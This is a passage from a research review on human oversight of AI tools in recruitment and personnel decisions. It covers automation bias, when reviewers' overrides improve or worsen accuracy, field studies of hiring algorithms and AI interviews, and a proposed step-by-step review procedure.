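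The 13% figure is weak evidence. The order of the tasks changed the overall difference between well-paid and low-paid jobs by a statistically significant amount, but none of the comparisons between individual groups was significant. The figure also combines scenarios with and without AI, so it describes how stereotyped people's choices were and does not show that the test made anyone more willing to depart from a recommendation. People's test scores did not help predict their decisions, so any benefit may have come from being reminded of stereotypes, and an employer could give that reminder more simply.

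### Attention and the order of a list

A ranking can determine the outcome even if the reviewer judges each file she opens independently. Suppose a tool ranks 200 applicants and a recruiter wants ten to interview. She starts at the top, finds about half of the applicants suitable, and stops after twenty. A suitable applicant ranked 150th gets no interview, even though the recruiter never read her file or agreed with the tool about her.

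All ten of this recruiter's interviewees came from the first tenth of the tool's list. The usual records would still make her look independent, because she turned down ten of the top twenty candidates, an override rate of 50% among the files she opened. To know how much the ranking influenced her, an employer would have to record which files she opened and how long she spent on each.

The order of the files she opens can also matter. If she spends three minutes on the first applicant and twenty seconds on the last, she has more time to notice an unexpected strength in the first. This follows from how people work through a list, but neither Wilson's nor Gaudeul's experiment can measure it in recruitment, because one presented five candidates together and the other presented pairs.

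### Less effort when the tool is usually right

The more accurate a tool is, the less a reviewer gains by checking it. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, uses a simple model to show how a better tool could therefore lead to worse decisions. In the model, the reviewer can accept a recommendation or investigate it, which takes effort but always gives her the right answer. She investigates only if the chance that the tool is wrong is large enough to justify the effort.

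A more accurate tool can lead a reviewer to make more mistakes. Suppose she gains 1 from a correct decision and loses 0.2 in effort by investigating. If a recommendation has a 25% chance of being wrong, she investigates and makes the right decision. If the chance is 15%, investigating isn't worth the effort, so she accepts the recommendation and is wrong 15% of the time.

Reviewers miss errors even when they try to find them. If a reviewer who investigates catches a share *k* of the tool's errors and creates no new ones, the weaker tool leaves 25 × (1 − *k*) errors per hundred decisions, while the better tool still leaves 15. The weaker tool gives better results only if the reviewer catches more than 40% of its errors, which an employer can't assume.

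Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and judged only whether the candidate's mathematical ability was high enough. The applications used data from people who had taken an OECD skills assessment, so Dell'Acqua could compare each decision with a measured ability. Recruiters had either no AI or a tool whose accuracy they knew, and they could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accurate decisions. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback after each. The table gives estimates for the remaining 32, excluding recruiters who failed an attention check.

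| Tool's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Almost 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters followed a tool more often when they knew it was more accurate, as the model predicts. Those with the 75% tool also spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool. They did not open noticeably more sections of the applications, so they spent the extra time reading or thinking about much the same information.

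The evidence that the better tool made people careless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each application as those with no tool, while those who knew their tool was unreliable spent much longer. The difference between 75% and 74% correct decisions could easily be chance. On a ten-point measure that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, the weaker tool improved accuracy by 0.29 points and the better one by 0.08, a difference on the border of statistical significance.

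A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the 85%-accurate tool would have been right about 85% of the time, well above this group's 74%. On balance, the group's overrides made its decisions worse. So although reduced effort can explain why a reviewer misses an error, the reviewer wouldn't necessarily do better by disagreeing more often.

The effect of experience depended on the tool's accuracy. Compared with no AI, the perfect tool raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points among recruiters with considerable HR experience and by 17 among the rest. With the 75% tool, the experienced recruiters gained about 3 points and the others almost nothing. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters being more inclined to think for themselves, which helps with a fallible tool and hurts with a perfect one.

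### Time pressure

Checking is harder to justify under a deadline. A reviewer with a free afternoon can telephone an applicant about a gap in her CV, but if the reviewer has forty files to finish by noon, the same call means that two or three other applicants get no attention. In Dell'Acqua's model, this makes investigating less worthwhile, so reviewers will accept recommendations they would otherwise have checked.

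Wilson and colleagues allowed four minutes per scenario to imitate real screening, in which a recruiter spends about a minute on each serious candidate. The time limit may have encouraged people to rely on the AI. But every participant had the same limit, so the experiment cannot show how much of the deference it caused.

More time does not guarantee more checking. Dell'Acqua hired recruiters for an hour to review 44 applications, which allows more than 80 seconds for each. Without AI, they spent about 20 seconds on each. If an employer doubles the time for each review, reviewers may therefore leave the extra time unused rather than make better decisions, unless they also have a reason to look for errors and some chance of finding them.

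### Blame for an override

Overriding a tool can be riskier for a reviewer than following it, even when her judgment is better. Suppose a manager is 60% sure that the tool has wrongly rejected an applicant. If she hires the applicant and is wrong, everyone will see the poor performance, and the record will show that she overrode the tool. If she accepts the rejection and is wrong, the applicant will do good work somewhere else and nobody will learn of the mistake. A manager who cares mainly about avoiding blame will therefore accept a rejection she thinks is probably wrong.

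None of the three experiments tested this, and participants could not lose their jobs over a bad choice. The nearest evidence comes from Gaudeul and colleagues' interviews with 13 of the professionals in their study. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override AI. An employee with this attitude could easily see a tool as part of company policy if the company has bought and approved it. But the interviews are more direct evidence of a wish to comply than of a fear of punishment.

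Following the tool isn't always safe either, because a recruiter can become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone" and take the blame for a discriminatory rejection the tool recommended. Whether reviewers feel safer following or overriding the tool probably depends on what happened to the last person who got it wrong. Employers also signal that they expect managers to accept a score when accepting it takes one click but overriding it takes half a page of writing.

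### Choices shaped before the review begins

The causes described so far assume that the reviewer has a recommendation to accept or reject. Generative AI can also influence a decision without making a recommendation. Between September and December 2025, Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States who had used generative AI in hiring (*Resume-ing Control*, 2026). Most felt that they controlled their hiring decisions and that AI only did low-level tasks, such as writing job criteria, producing scoring rubrics and summarising interviews. The researchers, however, call AI an "invisible architect" of the decisions that followed.

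The tool's influence on reviewers can begin with the job description. One director of recruitment described using AI to find patterns among people the company had talked to, turn those patterns into an ideal profile, and produce a job description and an interview plan. Suppose a haulage firm did this for its dispatchers, and most of the people it had talked to had degrees in logistics. The description might ask for a degree, although the work requires only experience. A reviewer who rejected an applicant without a degree would be applying the criteria correctly and would see no sign in the file that the criteria were wrong.

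The same problem can affect interviews through rubrics. Another director told the researchers, "we don't use AI to make any, like, real decisions in hiring". His firm used Google's Gemini to process conversations with hiring managers, then used AI to produce interview questions and rubrics. His team once used a rubric that nobody had checked. The seventh item should not have been there, and the team noticed it only after the rubric had distorted the ranking of candidates. Even careful interviewers using that rubric would all have made the same error.

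Summaries determine which facts reach the person who decides. One recruiter used AI to summarise candidates' answers and passed the result to the hiring manager. A full transcript was available, but he said people very rarely looked at it. If a dispatcher spends five minutes explaining how she rerouted twelve lorries during a flood, and the summary records only that she "discussed problem-solving", the manager has no reason to check the transcript. Recruiters also influence the summaries. Another recruiter told the software to summarise candidates' experience with large clients and put the answer into their scorecards, so anything she had not asked about was less likely to count.

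Some recruiters also let AI decide more than their own accounts suggested. One said she could "almost blindly" move the 15% of applicants a screening agent had approved to the next interview. She still felt in control because she had given the agent its instructions and was responsible for the result. Giving instructions is a real form of control, but she can't know from the instructions alone whether the agent applied them correctly to a particular applicant.

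An override log would not show any of this as deference. The manager who reads a poor summary has no score to override, and the interviewer who uses a faulty rubric still gives her own marks. People can write bad rubrics too, so the important thing is that someone who knows the job has examined the rubric. Several of these recruiters used AI's drafts with little or no editing.

The interviews show how AI can shape a decision in advance, but not how often it changes who gets the job. The 22 participants described their own work from memory, and the researchers did not compare their summaries with the original interviews. People who had declined to use generative AI were not eligible.

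### Losing the skill to disagree

Some of the recruiters that Surati and colleagues interviewed were becoming less able, or less willing, to work without AI. One no longer wanted to read long résumés. A junior recruiter worried that she might become unable to do her job without ChatGPT. A third used it to write screening questions about technologies she did not understand, and said she was "just reading from a prompter". If a candidate gave an unusual but correct answer, she would have little basis for recognising that it was correct.

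This kind of dependence is harder to correct than carelessness. A careless reviewer who has the necessary knowledge can start checking again when something goes wrong, but a reviewer who never learned to evaluate an answer cannot, however much time she has. Surati and colleagues found the problem particularly severe among junior recruiters, whom employers will rely on to supervise their tools in ten years.

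AI also helped some recruiters learn. One asked it to explain technical job descriptions in plain language, which made her conversations with candidates easier. Another learned to use a spreadsheet function that ChatGPT had first written for her. Whether recruiters learn or lose skills may depend on whether they use AI to understand a task or to avoid it. The study did not test recruiters' skills before and after they began using AI, so it supports a concern about deskilling but not an estimate of how much has occurred.

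### Distrusting a tool and following it anyway

These findings may seem to conflict with research in which people distrust algorithms. Dell'Acqua cites Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when avoiding them is an error. Wilson and colleagues cite Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) for evidence that recruiters' trust in unbiased AI recommendations depends partly on traits such as self-confidence. They also cite several studies, including Peng and colleagues (2022), that disagree about whether people amplify or reduce a tool's bias.

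The reviewer's situation explains much of the conflict between these findings. People seem most likely to follow a recommendation when they have no strong view of their own, as with Wilson's nearly identical candidates. They follow it less when they can see clear differences between applicants and already know what they want, as in Gaudeul's experiment. Knowing about a tool's mistakes also matters. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who had practised with feedback and knew how accurate their tool was, followed the weakest tool only about half the time.

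Gaudeul and colleagues also report that their professionals followed the generic AI more often when it favoured the kind of applicant they favoured themselves. They cite Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), who similarly found that public officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgment. A reviewer who does this would appear sceptical when she disagrees with the tool, but she would be least likely to catch the errors that match her own prejudices.

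People can also distrust one use of AI while relying on another. A recruiter in the Surati study did not trust AI at all to screen candidates, but was happy for it to summarise her interviews. Others were so suspicious of résumés polished by AI that they fell back on gut instinct and "vibe checks", but still used AI in their own work. Asking these recruiters whether they trusted AI would reveal little about which parts of a hiring decision they still made themselves.

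It is very difficult to prove that a reviewer deferred to the tool in a single real case. She may have accepted a score because the tool gave it, or because she read the file and agreed. The experiments could detect influence by comparing groups with and without AI, using candidates of equal quality or applicants with known performance, but an employer seldom knows who would have been the right choice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that, for now, expert testimony appears to be the only workable way to prove that automation bias affected a decision or that an oversight system is prone to it.

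## When overruling the tool helps and when it harms

An override can correct a wrong recommendation or reverse a right one. Whether review improves decisions depends on how often the tool is right, what share of its errors the reviewer corrects, and what share of its right recommendations the reviewer reverses.

### The condition for yes-or-no decisions

Suppose a tool recommends either an interview or a rejection, and is right with probability *a*. The catch rate *c* is the share of its wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate *f* is the share of its right recommendations that the reviewer reverses.

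The final decision can be right in two ways. Either the tool is right and the reviewer leaves its recommendation alone, which has probability *a*(1 − *f*), or the tool is wrong and the reviewer corrects it, which has probability (1 − *a*)*c*. Together these give

accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Without review, accuracy is simply *a*. Subtracting it shows that review changes accuracy by (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*, so review helps only if

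(1 − *a*)*c* > *af*

A reviewer helps only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose she overrules 30% of the tool's wrong recommendations and 5% of its right ones. She is then six times as likely to overrule the tool when it is wrong as when it is right. The table shows her effect on 1,000 decisions.

| Tool's accuracy | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Accuracy after review |
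|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 | 35 | 75.5% |
| 80% | 60 | 40 | 82.0% |
| 90% | 30 | 45 | 88.5% |
| 95% | 15 | about 48 | about 91.8% |

Her skill is the same in every row. With the 90% tool, she corrects 30 of the 100 errors but wrongly overrules 45 of the 900 right recommendations. She breaks even when the tool's accuracy is *c*/(*c* + *f*), or about 86%.

Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the 85% accurate tool made their decisions less accurate by overruling it. They were right 74% of the time, so they must have reversed at least about 13% of its correct recommendations, and more if they caught any of its errors.

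### Which cases to review

A tool can be accurate overall but much less accurate for some applicants. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 applicants have unbroken work histories and the tool is right about 90% of them, while the other 200 have career breaks and the tool is right about 70%. Without review, the tool makes 860 right decisions. That number falls to 859 if a reviewer checks every file, but rises to 871 if she checks only the 200 files with career breaks.

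An employer that looked only at the overall result would conclude that review achieved nothing, and might stop reviewing decisions for the 200 applicants it helped.

Review can lower accuracy even on files where the tool is often wrong, because the reviewer may judge the same files badly. If she shares the tool's bias against career breaks, she might catch only 5% of its errors on those files while also reversing 5% of its correct recommendations. Accuracy would then fall from 70% to 68%. Review raises accuracy only if the catch rate divided by the false override rate exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the tool's accuracy. For a tool that is right 70% of the time, that threshold is about 2.3. The employer therefore needs to estimate both rates for the kind of file it wants to review, for example by using seeded test cases.

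It usually makes sense to select files for review by likely causes of error, such as a career break, a garbled transcript or an interrupted online test. The reviewer then knows what to check and can ask about the break or arrange another test. Reviewing only the scores just below the cut-off is simpler but misses large errors. An applicant who lost 30 points because her connection failed will be far below the cut-off.

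### When the tool improves

Suppose a software update raises the tool's accuracy from 80% to 90%. The reviewer in the table used to add 2 percentage points to accuracy and now subtracts 1.5, although she is no worse at reviewing. To improve on the 80% tool, she had to be more than four times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a right one. That threshold rises to nine times with the 90% tool and nineteen times with a 95% tool.

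When the tool is accurate enough, even a reviewer who catches every error can lower overall accuracy by reversing correct recommendations. If the reviewer reversed 5% of correct recommendations, this would happen once the tool was right more than 1/(1 + 0.05), or about 95%, of the time.

In practice, *c* and *f* will probably change too. An update is likely to remove the obvious errors first, leaving ones that are harder to catch. But reviewers may overrule a tool less often when they know it is good, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did, and this lowers the false override rate. Nobody can tell in advance which effect will be larger, so an employer has to measure the rates again after a major update.

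The update may also leave some applicants no better off. If the tool becomes 95% accurate overall but is still right only 70% of the time about people with career breaks, reviewing their files is as useful as before. As a tool improves, an employer should generally review fewer files and expect a more specific reason for each override.

### Errors with unequal costs

The formula counts every error equally, but a wrongful dismissal usually does more harm than keeping an employee whom the firm had good reason to dismiss. Let *G* be the average benefit of a correct override and *L* the average loss from a wrong one. Review is then worthwhile, leaving aside the cost of the reviewer's time, if

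(1 − *a*)*cG* > *afL*

Suppose a tool recommends 1,000 dismissals and 900 of them are justified. The same reviewer prevents 30 wrongful dismissals but also blocks 45 justified ones. Accuracy falls, but review is still worthwhile if preventing a wrongful dismissal matters more than 1.5 times as much as carrying out a justified one. When hiring someone to drive hazardous loads, wrongly accepting an applicant may be the worse error. An unsafe driver can do so much damage that the employer should be wary of any override in an applicant's favour.

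Hiring also differs from the formula because places are limited. If a firm has ten interview slots, a reviewer who adds an applicant has to remove another, so the override helps only if the added applicant is better than the one removed.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied swaps of this kind at 15 firms that hired for the same low-skilled service job. The researchers could not name the job but compared it to data entry or call centre work. Applicants completed an online questionnaire on technical skills, personality, reasoning and job scenarios, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged hiring managers to use the ratings but did not require them to. After testing began, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires.

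The study's main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. These firms paid for weeks of training, and half of the employees who left did so within 99 days. The ratings predicted tenure. Among people who left, greens stayed 11% longer than yellows, and yellows 20% longer than reds. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. Testing increased tenure by about 25%.

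A manager who hires a yellow applicant over a green one may know something the test missed. She may also like the applicant for reasons that don't matter to the firm, or trust her own impressions too much. Hoffman and colleagues call the first private information and group the others together as bias, which in their model includes honest mistakes. The manager's payoff from hiring someone is

(1 − *k*)*q* + *kb*

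where *q* is the person's value to the firm, *b* is any other quality that appeals to the manager, and *k* is the weight she gives it, from 0 to 1. An unbiased manager has a *k* of 0. She cannot observe *q* directly but gets a noisy signal of it, for example from an interview. The less noise in the signal, the better her private information.

Better information and stronger bias both lead a manager to overrule the test more often, so telling them apart requires looking at the quality of her hires rather than the number of overrides. If managers overruled the test only when they knew better, those who did so most would hire the best people. If those managers make worse hires, bias or mistakes must be part of the reason.

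To compare managers fairly, the researchers had to allow for the applicants each one could choose from. They counted an exception each time a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better colour, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible in that pool. Suppose four greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. She has hired the yellow over three greens, making three exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made eight, the maximum, so her exception rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The average across all pools was 22%.

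Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, or about 10 percentage points, hires' tenures were about 6% shorter, even among managers at the same location with similar applicant pools. The gain from introducing the test was also much smaller at locations where managers went on to make many exceptions.

One check came close to directly comparing the applicants a manager passed over with the people hired instead. It used passed-over applicants who were hired from the same pool in a later month. Compared with the reds hired ahead of them, greens stayed about 14% longer and yellows about 12% longer. Greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate was imprecise.

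### Limits of the test study

The data recorded hires but not job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the researchers counted exceptions she never chose to make. They therefore repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this was less likely, and the result held.

Tenure is also an incomplete measure, because an employee who stays may still do poor work. But there was little sign that managers had sacrificed tenure for productivity. The researchers had data on output per hour for about a quarter of all hires, and in that group, people hired by managers with high exception rates produced no more than others.

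The study did not randomly give some managers more discretion than others, so unmeasured differences between managers could explain part of the result. It also compared managers' overall records, so some of their individual exceptions may have been excellent. A firm that banned all exceptions would lose those too. Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting discretion, particularly for managers who use it most, or giving managers more feedback on how their hires turn out.

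The finding applies best to simple jobs that people do alone. The HR managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their hiring mistakes. A line manager hiring for a complex job in her own team may have better private information. The paper cites research on a high-skilled service profession where managers' discretion over performance management was valuable.

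### Overruling an AI grader in Ghana

Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025), in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, ran an experiment that also let AI decide alone. A nonprofit organisation in Ghana was recruiting graduates to teach in poor rural schools. Its 697 applicants each answered six essay questions, and graders marked each answer from 1 to 5. Anyone who scored at least 18 points in total could attend an in-person assessment.

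The researchers randomly chose whose marks would count for each applicant: those of a person working alone, those of a person who could revise their mark after seeing GPT-4's, or those of GPT-4 alone. The staff who ran the in-person assessment had not marked the essays and did not know which method had selected each candidate.

Applicants screened by GPT-4 alone were 73% (about 11 percentage points) more likely to be hired than those screened by people alone. People with GPT-4's help did not do significantly better than people alone. Graders who initially disagreed with GPT-4 still gave a different final mark in more than 80% of cases, so its advice often had little chance to help.

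GPT-4's advantage may have come partly from giving higher marks on average, which would let more applicants reach the fixed cut-off and attend the assessment. Applicants still had to pass the assessment, so the human graders were probably rejecting some who would have succeeded. But the organisation would have to pay for more assessments to find them. The study also measured whether applicants got a job and did not measure how well they taught.

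The graders' distrust came from seeing AI-generated essays. Detection software flagged about 60% of applicants as having submitted at least one. The graders gave these essays high marks at first but became more sceptical as they read more of them. They were also about 25% less likely to follow GPT-4's advice on these essays. The marking criteria did not mention AI use, so the graders were applying their own standard. AI use might have been a clue to an applicant's motivation, but the graders' overrides did not lead to significantly more hires.

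These graders read the same essays as GPT-4 and could not question the applicants, so their frequent overrides are hard to justify. A newer model might mark the essays even better, but that would not help graders who keep their own marks.

### Recruiters and the balance of women and men

Human involvement had a better result in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), which measured the balance between women and men. The study covers 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex.

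For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through this list before searching the database, or skip it. The search results did not show names, photos or gender. Recruiters contacted about 23 candidates per vacancy.

The selection-rate ratio here is the selection rate for women divided by the rate for men. For each vacancy, the researchers estimated what would happen without recruiters by taking as many candidates from the top of the AI's list as the recruiter had contacted.

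| Candidates | Female-to-male ratio |
|---|---|
| AI's top picks, without a recruiter | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the list | 0.854 |
| – chosen from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| – found in the search that followed | 0.876 |

Women were therefore about 70% as likely as men to be among the AI's top picks, and about 85% as likely to hear from a recruiter who had looked at the list. Most of the advantage of combining the two came from the later search. The candidates recruiters chose from the list were slightly less balanced than those other recruiters found without it.

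The evidence that recruiters improved on the AI's list is fairly good. Across the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters looked at the list, the ratio was 0.710 for the AI's top picks and 0.791 for the people recruiters chose from it. Kaya and Bogers could not identify why recruiters chose more women, but they suggest that recruiters may have wanted a more diverse shortlist, consciously or not.

The evidence that people with AI do better than people alone is weaker, because recruiters chose when to look at the list, often based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed. The AI's top picks had a ratio of 0.710 where recruiters looked at the list and 0.699 across all vacancies, which implies about 0.68 where they skipped it. The two sets of vacancies therefore differed by about 0.03 without any recruiter input, which could account for much of the 0.041 gap between 0.813 and 0.854. The paper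 calls that gap statistically significant but gives its size as 0.063, which is the difference between 0.813 and 0.876.

A gender ratio closer to 1 does not show that the recruiters contacted better candidates, because Jobindex does not know whom its clients hired. The researchers did know which candidates responded positively. They found almost no relationship between the rate of positive responses and the gender ratio, so there was no sign that more balanced groups of candidates were less interested in the job.

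The main ratios also compare the people selected with everyone in the database, not with those qualified for each job, so they may partly reflect how few women work in some occupations. A separate analysis compared candidates within job categories, and women were still underrepresented in about 85% of the 87 categories.

Pooled figures can hide problems in the other direction too. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes an audit by Galdón-Clavell of a partly automated public employment service. Across about 497,000 records, the audit found parity overall but disparities by age and salary.

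### Why both studies can be right

Overrides were associated with shorter tenures in the American-led study of 15 firms and with a better gender balance in Denmark. These findings do not conflict, because the same overrides can shorten tenures and improve gender balance. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.7. A recruiter then replaces five of the men with five women, which raises the ratio to 40/45, or 0.89. That ratio does not depend on how long the five women stay in the job.

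The tools also had different weaknesses. The hiring test had a record of predicting tenure, so a manager who overruled it needed a good reason to expect a better result. Reviewers of the Danish software had more to correct, at least on gender, because it selected women at a much lower rate than men. Kaya and Bogers think it may have learned this from choices recruiters made when they could still see names and photos.

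Recruiters in Denmark could also search the whole database after seeing the list, so they could add people the AI had missed. A manager who only accepts or rejects a tool's shortlist cannot do this. The hiring managers could draw on interviews and CVs, but apparently did not use them well enough to improve on the test.

Human involvement does not always improve the balance between groups either. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, reviewers in Germany still favoured German applicants even when the AI ignored nationality. An employer therefore has to decide whether it wants overrides to improve performance, equal treatment or both, and measure each chosen result directly.

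### When AI interviews and people decide

In two recent studies, AI gathered information about candidates and people made the decisions. Jabarian and Henkel ran the larger one, with customer service applicants in the Philippines. Its main comparison covers 53,660 applications that they randomly assigned to an AI or a human interviewer, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*.

Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70% of those assigned to a person, an increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel report that the people hired were no less productive, so the additional offers do not seem to have gone to weaker candidates.

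The AI covered slightly more of the required topics than human interviewers did. Recruiters also gave its interviews higher marks than their own, mainly because fewer candidates received the lowest mark. But they relied less on the marks from AI interviews when making offers. A mark one standard deviation higher increased the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points when a recruiter had conducted the interview, but by only about 7 points when the AI had. After AI interviews, recruiters gave more weight to a standardised language test.

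This may have been sensible caution about an interview the recruiters had not conducted, or it may have wasted good information. The experiment cannot show which, because no applicants received a decision from the AI or from a fixed rule. It supports letting AI conduct interviews for human decision-makers, at least for this kind of job, but does not show that the recruiters decided better than software would have. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the firm that took part.

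*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether AI interviews help recruiters choose candidates. Two of its four authors work for micro1, the recruitment platform that made the interviewing software. In the first of the study's two field experiments, 1,108 applicants for junior technical jobs completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw only the applicants' CVs and a keyword-based score, while others also saw the AI's report on each applicant's skills. A hiring manager who knew nothing about the experiment then interviewed the shortlisted candidates.

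Of the candidates whom recruiters shortlisted with the report, 46% passed this final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. Only 140 candidates reached this stage, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 17 points. The researchers also had no data on later job performance, so the result covers only who passed the interview.

The report gave recruiters information that the CV lacked. In a second experiment, about 21% of applicants who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill that the AI found no sign of. An independent developer who reviewed 60 of the transcripts agreed with the AI on 96% of such skill ratings. Recruiters who saw the report chose people with weaker CV scores but stronger demonstrated skills. This could help a capable applicant with an unimpressive work history.

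However, the second experiment also showed how an AI interview can exclude people before a recruiter considers them. The researchers required a 30-to-40-minute interview for one real vacancy and invited 25,536 applicants to take it. About 75% of them (19,133 people) never completed it, so they had no low score for a recruiter to override. Recruiters were free to shortlist these applicants from their CVs but in practice considered only those who had finished the interview.

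## Designing the review of a single case

An employer can try to make reviewers more careful by telling them that the tool makes mistakes or that they are responsible for the result. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested both messages in an early experiment on automation bias in personnel selection. The warning about mistakes led people to look at more of the file but did not detectably improve their choices. Employers therefore have reason to change how reviewers work through a case, not only what reviewers are told beforehand.

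### Warnings, responsibility and detail

The experiment had 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, who played HR professionals. Each selected applicants for two posts, head of a marketing department and branch manager of a psychosocial facility. For each post, a dashboard rated ten applicants, and the participant had up to ten minutes to choose five. The researchers had made five applicants better suited than the others and planted three errors in the ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening an applicant's page.

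The study combined each of three sets of instructions with two kinds of score. All participants read how the dashboard worked. One group also read a warning that similar systems had made errors and an instruction to check all relevant information before deciding. Another read that EU data protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain their choices afterwards. Within each group, some participants saw a single percentage for each applicant, while others saw separate ratings out of five for education, abilities and personality.

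| Measure | Effect on checking | Effect on correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about errors | More detail pages opened for the first post (15.2 against 8.3), more time on interview transcripts for the second | None detected |
| Notice of responsibility | None detected | None detected |
| Separate ratings in place of one score | More time on the overview page only | None detected |

For the first post, people who had read the warning chose an average of 4.39 of the five best applicants, against 4.10 for those with basic instructions. For the second post, the averages were 4.39 with the warning and 4.46 with basic instructions. Scores this high leave little room for improvement, and with about 30 people in each instruction group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The warned group also rated their own decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 against 3.72. The warning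 may have made people surer of their choices without making them more accurate.

Participants who opened more pages chose better applicants, and Kupfer and colleagues recommend both warning reviewers and showing them data that is less aggregated. But these participants may already have been more careful readers and better judges. The comparison between one score and three ratings does not have this problem, and it showed no gain in accuracy.

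*The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024) comes from the same research group and used a similar dashboard, so its results may not be independent confirmation. Participants paid more attention to applicants near the top of the AI's ranking. Those who looked at all the applicants about equally often searched more thoroughly and chose better. Again, messages about responsibility or the AI's shortcomings did not change this relationship.

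### A review in seven steps

The steps in the procedure below are ordered so that checking is part of the work. None of the studies in this section tested the whole sequence, and the evidence for some steps comes from medicine or other fields.

| Step | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix job-related criteria | Standards that shift to fit a candidate or a score | A laboratory study of hiring |
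| 2. Read the evidence | Relying on a score or summary that misstates the file | Correlations in hiring experiments |
| 3. Record a provisional judgment | Anchoring on the tool's score | Mixed, mostly from outside HR |
| 4. See the tool's output | Missing something the tool picked up | Tests of hiring models, without reviewers |
| 5. Examine disagreements | Adopting or dismissing the tool's view without a reason | Mostly from outside HR |
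| 6. Ask for missing context | Treating an unknown as a failing | From outside HR |
| 7. Decide and give reasons | A decision nobody can check | Little direct evidence |

The full procedure is too slow for every applicant to a popular job, so an employer has to choose which files get it.

### Criteria and evidence before scores

Before anyone applies, a person who knows the job writes down what it requires and what would count as evidence. For a dispatcher, one criterion might be "does not release hazardous loads without the right papers", with a note that either a certificate or a convincing account of past practice is enough. Without such a list, a reviewer who sees a high score can justify it by deciding afterwards that something in the file is essential. If generative AI drafted the criteria, someone can also use this step to remove a degree requirement that the work doesn't justify.

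*Increasing systematicity leads to better selection decisions* supports this step with a laboratory experiment. Participants had the same information about the applicants but different aids for processing it. Adding a rating tool to a job analysis led to somewhat better choices, particularly when participants were also more motivated. Writing the criteria might take a manager an hour per vacancy, which is little time per applicant. The greater drawback is that fixed criteria can exclude a strength nobody thought of, so the form should have a space for other job-related evidence.

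The reviewer then reads the original material, such as the CV, the recorded answers or, for an employee, the work log behind a rating. An AI summary can't replace it. This step usually takes the most time, but an employer can shorten it by having the reviewer start with the answers that bear on the essential criteria.

### Judging before seeing the advice

The reviewer now rates the candidate on each criterion and enters a provisional decision. The options must include "Cannot tell". To limit anchoring, the software reveals the tool's output only after the reviewer has entered the ratings and decision.

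In hiring, most of the direct evidence on when to show reviewers an automated ranking concerns how they feel. Kupfer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who saw the ranking before reading about the applicants were less satisfied with their decisions, and less confident in their abilities, than people who saw it afterwards. Satisfaction matters to an employer that wants reviewers to follow a procedure, but it doesn't show that those who saw the ranking afterwards chose better.

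Evidence on accuracy comes mainly from other fields. "Cognitive forcing" measures interrupt automatic acceptance of advice, for example by making people commit to a judgment before they see it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises earlier experiments in which such measures reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. It also cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing measures did not reduce the bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

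Even experts who commit to a view first often move a long way when the advice appears. A common measure of this movement is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a reviewer gives an interview 7, sees the tool's 4 and settles on 5.5, the weight given to the tool's advice is (5.5 − 7)/(4 − 7) = 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured this weight among pathology experts and found an average of 0.51, or about halfway to the AI's estimate. The experts moved toward the AI's estimate whether doing so would make their first estimate better or worse, and they appeared to move further under time pressure.

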